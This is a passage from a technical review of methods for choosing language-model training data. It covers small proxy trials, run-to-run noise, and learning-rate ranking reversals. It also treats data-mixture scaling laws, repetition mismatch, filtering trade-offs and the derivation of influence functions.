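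Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended the use of answer probabilities. They ran each model over solutions written by an expert (a person or a strong language model) and recorded how well the model predicted each token. They created 80 metrics by combining ten measures, such as the rank of the expert's token among the model's guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens. On the DataDecide recipes, their best metric needed about 10,000 times less compute than ordinary benchmark scores to reach the same decision accuracy.

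A developer would have to know in advance which of the 80 metrics to use. In another test, Patel and colleagues used the metrics to rank 18 finished models by how well they reason. The best single metric had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the true scores when they chose it using all the results. The correlation fell to 0.54 when they chose the metric on some benchmarks and tested it on others. A learned combination of all 80 metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

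### How often chance picks the winner

For some DataDecide recipes, the standard deviation between 1-billion-parameter runs was as high as 2 points on most benchmarks.

Suppose recipe A is truly better than recipe B by $\delta$ points, and the scores of single runs vary around each recipe's average with standard deviation $\sigma$. A team trains $n$ models on each recipe and picks the recipe with the higher mean. If the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the difference between the two means is also normal, with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The probability of picking A is then

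$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a gap of 1 point, a standard deviation of 2 and one run each, this is $\Phi(0.354)$, or 64 per cent.

| True gap (standard deviation 2) | One run each | Three runs each | Runs of each recipe for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 64% | 73% | 22 |
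| 2 points | 76% | 89% | 6 |
| 4 points | 92% | 99% | 2 |

Halving the gap between two recipes roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to tell which is better. A deviation of 2 points is the upper end of what Magnusson and colleagues observed, and an average over ten benchmarks should vary less than a single benchmark. The calculation also gives only the chance of picking the recipe that is better at the trial's size, which may not be the better one at full size.

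The same noise affects the 1-billion-parameter runs that DataDecide uses to check its predictions. If two recipes truly differ by 1 point on a benchmark and runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points, the worse recipe will have the higher mean over three runs 27 per cent of the time. Some of the prediction errors behind the 80 per cent figure may therefore come from noise in these runs, and even a perfect prediction method would not reach 100 per cent.

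Noise matters much less when the effect is large. In *ReScraper*, the standard deviation between runs was about a third of the gap between the two web corpora. By the formula above, comparing one run of each would identify the better corpus about 99 per cent of the time. Because of the cost, the researchers repeated runs only at their smallest model size, which they describe as common practice. Applying the 99 per cent figure to larger models therefore assumes that their runs are no noisier.

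Fine-tuning can be much noisier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported three repeated runs of the Greek reasoning model, and their scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With that much noise and a true gap of 6.3 points, a team comparing three runs of each recipe would still pick the better one 96 per cent of the time, by the formula above. Detecting the gap reliably would take about 11 runs of each, so a team needs less evidence to choose between two recipes than to show that they differ.

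### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Repeating runs does not help if the trial consistently favours the wrong recipe. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang and colleagues argue that this can happen when every recipe is trained with the same hyperparameters, because a recipe that loses at those settings could still win with settings tuned for it.

The researchers tested 23 training data recipes. Ten are mixtures of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and three are well-known web datasets. Six combine web text that a simple model scored as more similar to Wikipedia with text it scored as less similar, and four are versions of DCLM with stricter removal of repetitive text. For the large models, the researchers searched over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small.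 The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

A reversal also occurred among the six mixtures of web text, as it had between two versions of DCLM. In models of 1 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.003, the best mixture appeared to be 70 per cent Wikipedia-like text and 30 per cent other text. But when each mixture was trained at its own best learning rate, the 50:50 mixture had a loss more than 0.05 lower than the 70:30 mixture. Mixtures with more Wikipedia-like text did best at higher learning rates, so a trial at a high rate favoured them.

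Wang and colleagues explain such reversals by considering a single training step. Let $\nabla\ell$ be the gradient of the loss on the training data and $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the loss on held-out text. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell$. A Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in the held-out loss:

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta a + \frac{\eta^2}{2} b, \qquad a = \nabla\ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla\ell, \qquad b = \nabla\ell^{\top} H \, \nabla\ell.$$

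The number $a$ measures how well the training gradient lines up with the direction that improves the held-out loss. The matrix $H$ describes how the held-out loss curves, so $b$ measures how quickly the benefit wears off as the step gets longer. Now compare datasets 1 and 2:

$$\Delta\ell_1 - \Delta\ell_2 \approx -\eta(a_1 - a_2) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}(b_1 - b_2).$$

If dataset 1 has both the larger $a$ and the larger $b$, it is better at low learning rates and worse at high ones. The ranking changes where the two terms cancel, at

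$$\eta^* = \frac{2(a_1 - a_2)}{b_1 - b_2}.$$

Take $a_1 = 3$, $b_1 = 40$, $a_2 = 2$ and $b_2 = 20$, which are invented numbers. The ranking then changes at $\eta^* = 0.1$:

| Learning rate | Change in loss, dataset 1 | Change in loss, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.100 | −0.075 |
| 0.10 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | −0.075 |

If two datasets have nearly equal values of $a$, the reversal can happen at a very low rate.

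Real training takes thousands of steps, so Wang and colleagues also measured the first term, $a$, directly, adding it up over the first 2,000 steps for a 125-million-parameter model on each recipe. Even at ordinary learning rates, ranking the recipes by this sum gave a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned large models' ranking, compared with below 0.4 when ranking them by the small model's actual loss. This supports the view that the small model's gradients contain the information needed to rank the recipes and that long steps obscure it.

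### A very small learning rate

When the learning rate $\eta$ is tiny, $\eta^2$ is far smaller still, so the ranking depends almost entirely on $a$. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the proxy models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. These models learn too slowly to be useful themselves, but they are needed only for their ranking.

When three kinds of proxy model were trained at ordinary learning rates, their rankings had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from a tuned 774-million-parameter model. At learning rates below $10^{-4}$, the correlations rose above 0.92. The paper reports a correlation above 0.95 between the rankings from a 125-million-parameter proxy and a tuned 1-billion-parameter target. If the scores are roughly normal, rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.95 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78 and 90 per cent.

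The paper's introduction gives $10^{-5}$ as the learning rate that produced the 0.95, but the caption to the plot of the same comparison gives $10^{-6}$. The ordinary rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The general advice for language models is to use a rate between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, so the evidence supports that range better than either value. If the rate is too low, the computer rounds away the changes to the parameters. The researchers trained their proxy models in 32-bit precision, and teams that store parameters in fewer bits would reach this limit at a higher rate.

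Low rates also reduced the differences between runs with different seeds. With a 70-million-parameter proxy, the ranking was already reliable after 27 per cent of the planned steps, so the method should save compute as well as improve the ranking.

The one-step formula supports the remedy, a tiny learning rate, less well than it explains the reversals. At a dataset's best learning rate, $a/b$, the loss falls by $a^2/(2b)$, which depends on $b$ as well as $a$. In the invented example, dataset 1 is also better by this measure, with a fall of 0.1125 compared with 0.1. If $b_1$ were 50 instead of 40, the best possible fall for dataset 1 would be 0.09. Dataset 1 would still look better at a tiny learning rate, but dataset 2 would be better after tuning.

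Wang and colleagues also prove that low learning rates preserve the ranking in a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. The proof assumes that the network is wide and is trained until it is close to its final solution, but real proxy models trained at these rates stop far short of theirs. The evidence for using low rates is therefore mainly experimental. The main measure in the experiments was loss on the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes consist of text from the Pile, which may have made some comparisons easy. However, the low rate also improved the rankings on nearly all the separate text sources and benchmarks.

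The two studies also address somewhat different questions. Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by model size, not by recipe, even in the target runs, so some of their top recipes may have ranked highest because they best suited those learning rates.

### Targets beyond a billion parameters

Neither study tests a target model much larger than 1 billion parameters. In DataDecide, the 1-billion-parameter model has about 8 times as many parameters as the 150-million-parameter model and uses about 50 times as much compute. A developer who uses a 1-billion-parameter proxy to choose data for a 100-billion-parameter model, with the same number of tokens per parameter, assumes that the ranking of datasets will hold across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The results at smaller sizes do not provide an error rate for an increase that large. Wang and colleagues also leave open how large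 a proxy should be relative to its target.

Both studies also leave out other common training conditions. DataDecide uses a single number of tokens per parameter and tests mainly multiple-choice questions. Its released benchmark scores for 750-million-parameter models stop at 41 per cent of the planned training, as *Meta Models* (2026) points out, so they are a poor substitute for finished runs near the target size. Wang and colleagues varied the number of tokens per parameter from 20 to 160 and still found correlations above 0.85, but with only 14 recipes and a target of 410 million parameters. They never trained on the same text twice. Repetition can change the ranking even from one very small model size to another. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), the better of two repetition counts at 35 million parameters was the worse one at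 80 million. Neither study follows the models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which might change how the pretraining recipes compare.

For fine-tuning data, there is a small test with a larger target. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search for good recipes with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after which the researchers tried seven of the recipes on a 7-billion-parameter one. These are the results for the top five:

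| Recipe | Score at 1.5 billion | Score at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 51.92 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 51.90 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 51.76 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 50.33 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 49.22 |

The same five recipes were the best at both model sizes, and at least 17 of the 21 pairs kept their order. That is close to the 80 per cent in DataDecide, though seven recipes are too few for a firm estimate. The gaps between recipes were less stable than the order. Recipe 3 was almost 6 points behind recipe 2 with the small model, but the two were almost level with the large one. A developer who used the small model to reject every recipe more than 5 points behind the winner would have rejected one that was about as good with the large model.

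A safer use of small trials is to eliminate the clearly bad recipes and test several of the others on a larger model. Wang and colleagues took the top $k$ recipes from a small trial, found the best of them at full size, and measured how far its loss was above that of the best recipe available. With ordinary learning rates and a small $k$, the gap could exceed 0.25.

### Short tests on the full-size model

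In fine-tuning, a developer can avoid the change of scale by training the real model and stopping early. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a fine-tuned model's final score from a 100-step trial. It combines 10 measurements from the trial, such as how fast the loss falls and how much the gradients vary, with 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates. A program trained on earlier fine-tuning runs turns these 24 numbers into a predicted score.

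One study used more than 1,300 runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 370 of them kept for testing, to develop a program that predicts MMLU accuracy. Its predictions had a typical error of 1.47 points, and 95.1 per cent were within 3 points of the real score. They are accurate enough to stop many bad runs early. In an example with ten candidate runs, six of which would have failed, this reduced compute by 37 per cent. The predictions are less useful for choosing between two good datasets. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, they would correctly rank two datasets whose real scores differ by 1 point only about 68 per cent of the time. A developer also needs many finished runs to train the program.

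Two models with the same scores may learn different amounts from the same data. In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) used short test updates to predict how a model will respond to training. They made four copies of each model and trained each copy for eight steps on a different artificial task, such as rewriting symbols or adding up the entries of a table. They recorded how each update changed the model's loss on mathematics, code, science, reading and general text. From these changes, they predicted the effect of eight steps of training on real examples from mathematics, code, science or reading alone.

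The researchers developed the method on three families of models with about 7 billion parameters, then finalised their predictions for two new families before measuring the real effects. For Granite-3.1-8B, the typical error was 0.54 in standardised units, compared with 1.17 for predictions from the model's current abilities alone. For GLM-4-9B, the test updates also helped greatly, but one of the two prediction formulas gave the wrong direction for the effect of science training. The real effect had the same direction in four repeat runs, so chance in a single run does not explain the mistake.

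The test updates helped less with choosing data. Given a goal, such as improving mathematics, the method picked the best of the four kinds of training for Granite 64 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when the choice was based on the model's current abilities. Averaging how the three earlier model families had responded at the same stage did about as well, at 65 per cent. Each update used only 32 examples and changed a small set of added parameters, so developers cannot yet use these results to predict what a full fine-tuning run would do.

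## Why the best data mixture changes with the size of the training run

Developers can combine data sources in any proportions, so researchers can't test every mixture. Instead, they train small models on a sample of mixtures, fit a function that predicts the loss from the proportions, and look for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. This works well in some tests, but the prediction can be badly wrong when the real run is much longer than the trials. Good text is scarce, so a longer run has to repeat it more often or use more of other data.

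### From proportions to a predicted optimum

Let $h_1, \dots, h_k$ be the shares of $k$ sources in a data mixture. The shares add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. Mao and Du (2026) point out in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* that statisticians have long studied the same problem in food, where taste depends on the proportions of the ingredients.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, find a mixture in four steps:

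1. They train many small models on random mixtures and record each model's loss on some held-out text.
2. They fit a regression that predicts the loss from the shares.
3. They use it to predict the loss for a very large number of new mixtures, and average the 100 best.
4. They train the large model on that average.

The simplest regression is linear:

$$\hat y = \omega_0 + \omega_1 h_1 + \dots + \omega_k h_k.$$

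A linear formula always predicts the lowest loss for a run that uses only the source with the lowest $\omega$, never for a mixture. Liu and colleagues therefore also used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and can represent sources that work better together. Mao and Du represent these interactions explicitly by adding a term $\beta_{ij} h_i h_j$ for each pair of sources. When they reanalysed the RegMix data, scientific papers from arXiv and code from GitHub looked weak by their separate coefficients, but both had strongly negative terms with web text (−2.62 and −2.24), which means that combining either with web text lowers the loss. In an even split of web text and arXiv papers, the pair's term lowers the fitted loss by $2.62 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or about 0.66.

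Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with 1 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens from a mixture of 17 Pile sources. Together these runs took about 2 per cent of the compute needed to train one target model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. The goal was a low loss on the Pile's web text. For 64 target models trained on new mixtures, the ranking predicted by LightGBM had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ranking, compared with 0.88 for the linear formula. Mao and Du calculated that LightGBM's decision accuracy was 93 per cent.

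The gain on benchmarks was smaller. The model trained on RegMix's predicted mixture averaged 47.3, compared with 45.1 for the proportions the Pile's creators chose and 46.8 for web text alone. Run-to-run variation could explain the half-point lead over web text.

Random mixtures are also easy to rank, because many of them are plainly bad. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, checked how well such trials rank the good ones. They trained 96 reference models on 50 billion tokens each and compared their benchmark ranking with that of proxy models:

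| Tokens per proxy model | Rank correlation, all mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 4 billion | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 12 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |

A correlation weakens when it is measured over a narrower range, but a developer has to choose a mixture within that range. The search also trained 112 proxy models on 12 billion tokens each, which in total is 27 times as many tokens as one reference run. Li and colleagues did about as well with 210 billion tokens. They trained one model per source, then averaged the models' parameters in the proportions of each candidate mixture.

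### A formula that includes the size of the run

RegMix assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same at every model size and length of training. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, offer two formulas, one with this assumption and one without it. Both start from a standard scaling law for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

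The loss falls towards a floor $E$ as the model and the data grow. The *additive* law gives the mixture a term of its own:

$$L(N, D, h) = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Changing the mixture then shifts the loss by the same amount at every size, so the best mixture never changes. The *joint* law also lets $A$ and $B$ depend on the mixture:

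$$A^h = \Big(\sum_i C_i^A h_i\Big)^{\gamma^A}, \qquad B^h = \Big(\sum_i C_i^B h_i\Big)^{\gamma^B}.$$

Under the joint law, the ranking of two mixtures can reverse as the training run grows, because the mixture with the lower loss floor may approach it more slowly. As an invented example, suppose mixture P has a loss of $2.2 + 0.8/\sqrt{D}$ and mixture Q a loss of $2.0 + 1.6/\sqrt{D}$, with $D$ in billions of tokens. At 1 billion tokens, P has the lower loss (3.0 versus 3.6). The two are equal at 16 billion, and at 100 billion Q has the lower loss (2.16 versus 2.28).

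Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven sources from the public SlimPajama collection, then predicted the losses of 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.31 per cent on web text from C4 to 4.45 per cent on Wikipedia. The joint law reduced the Wikipedia error to 2.09 per cent but did slightly worse on several other sources. These errors are small for a forecast of loss, though the test covered only four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. They may be too large for ranking good mixtures, whose losses can easily differ by less than 0.03, or 1 per cent of a loss of 3.

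The researchers also used the additive law to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, the collection of instructions and answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on that mixture. The model's median score on a set of benchmark tasks was 58, compared with 53 for equal shares and 52 for SlimPajama's natural proportions. The runs for fitting the laws took about four times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter run. A developer could use much less, since 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit and the researchers had used up to 60.

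When every source was plentiful, the best mixture changed only modestly with size. In experiments with text and images, the mixtures calculated from the joint law had more plain text for larger models, and fewer documents that mix text with images for longer runs. But models trained on these mixtures did about as well as models trained on the single mixture calculated from the additive law.

Other researchers give model size a larger role. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a law that led to better mixtures than RegMix or the additive law in four experimental settings. Part of the paper's explanation is "capacity competition", which means that the data sources have to share a limited number of parameters. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports gains from a size-dependent law on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which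 about 1.2 billion are active at a time.

If the best mixture depends on how long a model has trained, it may also change during a single run. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that proportions learned from short runs worked better when they were adjusted throughout the full run. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) extended RegMix in *REGMIX-D* by predicting a new mixture at five points in training. Their 1-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 47.4 for a fixed RegMix mixture.

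### Repetition mismatch

RegMix and the laws of Shukor and colleagues take no account of how often a run repeats each source. A few repeats do little harm. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes through a dataset help roughly as much as the same amount of new text, and that further passes help less and less. The number of passes through a source is

$$r = \frac{T h}{n},$$

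where $T$ is the length of the run in tokens, $h$ is the source's share and $n$ is its size.

Suppose a developer has 120 million good tokens and makes them half of the mixture. A run of 1.2 billion tokens needs 600 million good ones, so it passes through the source 5 times. A trial one sixteenth as long has 75 million tokens and needs 37.5 million good ones, so it covers only 0.31 of the source. Both runs use the same proportions, but the trial measures the value of fresh good text, while the real run trains on each good token five times. To match the real run, the developer must also cut the source to one sixteenth, or 7.5 million tokens, so that the trial makes $37.5/7.5 = 5$ passes.

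Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how much this matters. They mixed FineWeb, a large web collection, with a small high-quality source, either WikiText (117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles) or 120 million tokens of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They trained models of five sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, to find the share of high-quality text that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same source. They repeated the search at five training lengths, first with the whole source available and then with the source cut in proportion to the length of the run.

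For the largest model on WikiText, they found these best shares (the passes follow from the formula above):

| Length of run (tokens) | Best share, whole source | Passes through WikiText | Best share, source cut to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (target) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

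With the whole source available, pure WikiText did best in the shortest trial, but the best share in the target run was 15 per cent, so the predicted proportion was off by 0.85. Matching the trial's repetition to the target run's reduced the error to 0.10. For PubMed, it reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.15. WikiText's best share shrank because the best number of passes over it rose only from 2 to about 5 (third column) while the run became 16 times as long.

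An error of 0.10 still matters when the best share is 0.15, because a share of 0.05 would give the target model 1.6 passes through WikiText, a third of the best number. In all ten combinations of model size and source, the shortest matched trial underestimated the best share of good text, perhaps because a model can learn less from a source cut to one sixteenth of its size.

### What repetition control costs and where it fails

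A team can also keep the whole source, run trials at several lengths and extend the trend to the full run. For the largest model on WikiText, Zhou and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best number of passes at each length. With two lengths the error was 0.09, about as good as one matched trial. With three it was 0.05 and with four 0.01, both better than matching. But trying one mixture at two, three or four lengths takes 19, 44 or 94 per cent of the tokens in a full run, compared with 6 per cent for one matched trial. Each additional mixture adds the same amount again, so testing ten mixtures takes 62 per cent of a full run's tokens even with matched trials.

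Matching failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. Its matched trial on WikiText had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the unmatched trial. This model did best with about 24 passes through WikiText in the target run, but one sixteenth of WikiText is only 7 million tokens, too few to learn from when repeated that many times.

Finding the best mixture of WikiText, PubMed and FineWeb required more trials. For the 757-million-parameter model, trials at one matched length predicted that the best mixture would be 85 per cent web text, but it was actually 65 per cent. Adding trials at a second length gave the correct percentage. For the 124-million-parameter model, it took trials at four lengths to come close.

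Zhou and colleagues ran most settings only once, but when they repeated ten of them with three seeds each, the loss varied by less than 0.01. A more serious limit is that they measured loss only on the good sources, so a developer who wants a model with broad abilities might need more web text than these results suggest. Nobody has yet shown that the mixture chosen by matching gets the best benchmark scores.

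Other researchers account for repetition in the scaling law instead of in the trial run. *InfoLaw* (2026) presents a scaling law that includes both source quality and the number of repeats. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) replaces the token count with "effective data", in which repeated tokens count for less than new ones. Its experiments showed that when good text is scarce, loosening the filter works better than repeating the same text too often.

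### Why a filter can help a short run and hurt a long one

A strict filter leaves less text to train on. If it keeps a tenth of a collection, a run of a given length has to make ten times as many passes through that tenth as it would through the whole collection.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that the best training data for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, depends on the size of the training run. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web and used a popular filter to keep the 10% whose captions best matched their images. When models trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy across 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered data gave better results. At that point, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair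 more than 30 times.

They model the error after $n$ examples as $y = an^b + d$, where a more negative $b$ means faster learning. Each repeat then weakens the exponent:

$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}.$$

Here $b_{k+1}$ applies when the model sees an example for the $(k+1)$th time, and $\tau$ is the number of repeats it takes to halve the exponent. If $\tau$ were 10, an example's exponent would fall to an eighth of its original value after 30 repeats. Worse data that the model has seen only a few times can then be more useful than better data it has seen many times. In their experiments, as with BETR, the strictest filter worked best for the shortest runs and the loosest for the longest.

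### When unfiltered text overtakes filtered text

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether language models need data filtering at all. They drew 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters that kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models of several sizes for many different durations and measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections of text.

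The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with four of the five filtered sets than with unfiltered text, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the unfiltered pool. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually gave better results than every filtered set. These included the sets that kept about half of the pool, as well as the most strictly filtered set, which had only 14 million tokens and which a large model was bound to exhaust.

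Mohri and colleagues think that large models have room to learn from bad text without losing what they learn from good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model. Suppose the data come from several prediction tasks whose inputs do not overlap, and the model's *rank* $r$ limits how many separate patterns it can store. Its lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise},$$

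where $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_\rho$ measure the strength of the $\rho$ patterns in the data. A model with $r \ge \rho$ stores them all, so the junk costs it nothing. A smaller model keeps the strongest patterns and loses the rest, some of which may come from the good text.

Mohri and colleagues also added web documents with the words in random order. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with this scrambled text than without it, except when the added text was eight times the size of the original pool. (In that case, performance had not yet levelled off when they stopped training.) Scrambled documents still show which words occur together. However, they expect a model to learn a false statement, such as "Copenhagen is the capital of France", if it appears often in the training data. They found few such errors when they searched Common Crawl for documents related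 to benchmark questions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it.

The compute at which unfiltered text wins rises steeply with the size of the pool. For a 1-billion-parameter model, these are the approximate points at which it overtook RefinedWeb, a set of filters that keeps 13 per cent of the text. The last column again counts six operations per parameter per token:

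| Unfiltered pool (tokens) | Passes through the pool | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion | $4 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | $4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | $6 \times 10^{20}$ |

A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much compute. Larger models needed fewer passes over the pool, and an 80-million-parameter model never reached the crossing with the 10-billion-token pool.

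Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that the crossing would occur near $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ for the largest current pretraining runs. They got a similar total whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool, but the first assumption implies a model with roughly 17 trillion parameters and the second implies roughly 170 trillion. The pool is also 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

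Developers with access to all of Common Crawl should therefore still filter it. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, and they cite a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which training repeatedly on strictly filtered text beat using a looser filter at lower compute. But a developer with only 10 billion tokens of raw text, as might happen in a less common language, could afford to train a 1-billion-parameter model to the point where filtering stops helping, if the results for Common Crawl also hold for the smaller collection.

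## How influence is estimated without retraining

Trial runs and mixture laws compare whole recipes. Measuring the effect of one example on a finished model would require retraining the model without it, which is too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. Methods of *training data attribution* instead estimate the effect from gradients, computed on the finished model or during its training. The best known method, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics, and most of the others approximate or extend it.

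### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning. Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead, and call the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

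$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the new minimum lies close to the old one, and a straight-line approximation around $\hat\theta$ gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H(\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0.$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$, so the minimum moves by

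$$\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

To find what this movement does to the loss on a test example, multiply it by the gradient of that loss. The influence of $z$ on the test example is the resulting change per unit of $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

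Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

The training example's gradient gives the strength and direction of its pull on the parameters. The Hessian describes the curvature of the training loss, which reflects how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. The same pull moves the parameters further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the parameters, and the test gradient determines whether that change raises or lowers the test loss.

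Correcting for curvature with the inverse Hessian can change which examples look harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influences on a picture of a 7. Every 7 in the training data appeared to help when they left out the correction, but many turned out to be harmful when they included it.

With this sign convention, a positive influence means that giving the example more weight raises the test loss, so the example is harmful. Many papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example. Anyone who ranks data by published scores has to check which convention the scores follow.

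### An example with four numbers

If a model with a single parameter $\theta$ is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the squared loss $L = \tfrac12 (z-\theta)^2$, the loss is lowest at their mean, 4. The gradient for a number $z$ is $\theta - z$ and the Hessian is 1, so extra weight $\varepsilon$ on $z$ moves the mean by about $\varepsilon(z - 4)$. Removing a number corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/4$.

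| Change to the data | True change in the mean | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the weight of 10 by a tenth | −0.154 | −0.15 |
| Remove 10 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Remove 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Remove 3 and 10 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

The estimate is nearly right for the small reweighting, but it is too small by a quarter when one number is removed and by half when two are removed. This is because the calculation still divides by four when only three or two numbers are left. For a mean, the estimate always equals the true change multiplied by the share of the data that remains. With a million numbers, the error from removing one is negligible, but the estimate for removing half of them is still half the true change.

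Even exact estimates for single examples may not add up to the effect of removing them as a group. The true effects of removing 10 and 3 separately add up to −1.67, but the effect of removing both is −2.5, because each remaining number counts for more once one has been removed.

Predicting the change in test loss adds another approximation. If the test number is 2, its loss at the mean of 4 is 2, and the influence of 10 on it is +12, so 10 is harmful. Removing 10 moves the mean to 2 and the test loss falls to zero, a change of −2. The formula predicts a change of −3, which would make the loss negative, because it uses the slope of the test loss at 4 and ignores that the slope flattens as the mean approaches 2.

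### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation depends on three assumptions:

- **Training reaches a minimum.** Otherwise $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is not zero and does not drop out. Developers usually stop training a neural network earlier.
- **The loss curves upwards in every direction.** Otherwise the Hessian may have no inverse, or its inverse may point the wrong way. The loss of a neural network has many flat directions and some that curve downwards.
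- **There is only one minimum.** Otherwise retraining may end somewhere else entirely, even without a change in the data.

The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a *damping* term $\lambda I$ so that the sum has an inverse. This makes the calculation possible, but it is still unclear what the result measures.

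In early tests on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the effect of removing examples and retraining. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. In that test, however, they did not retrain from scratch after removing each example, but continued training the finished network without it.

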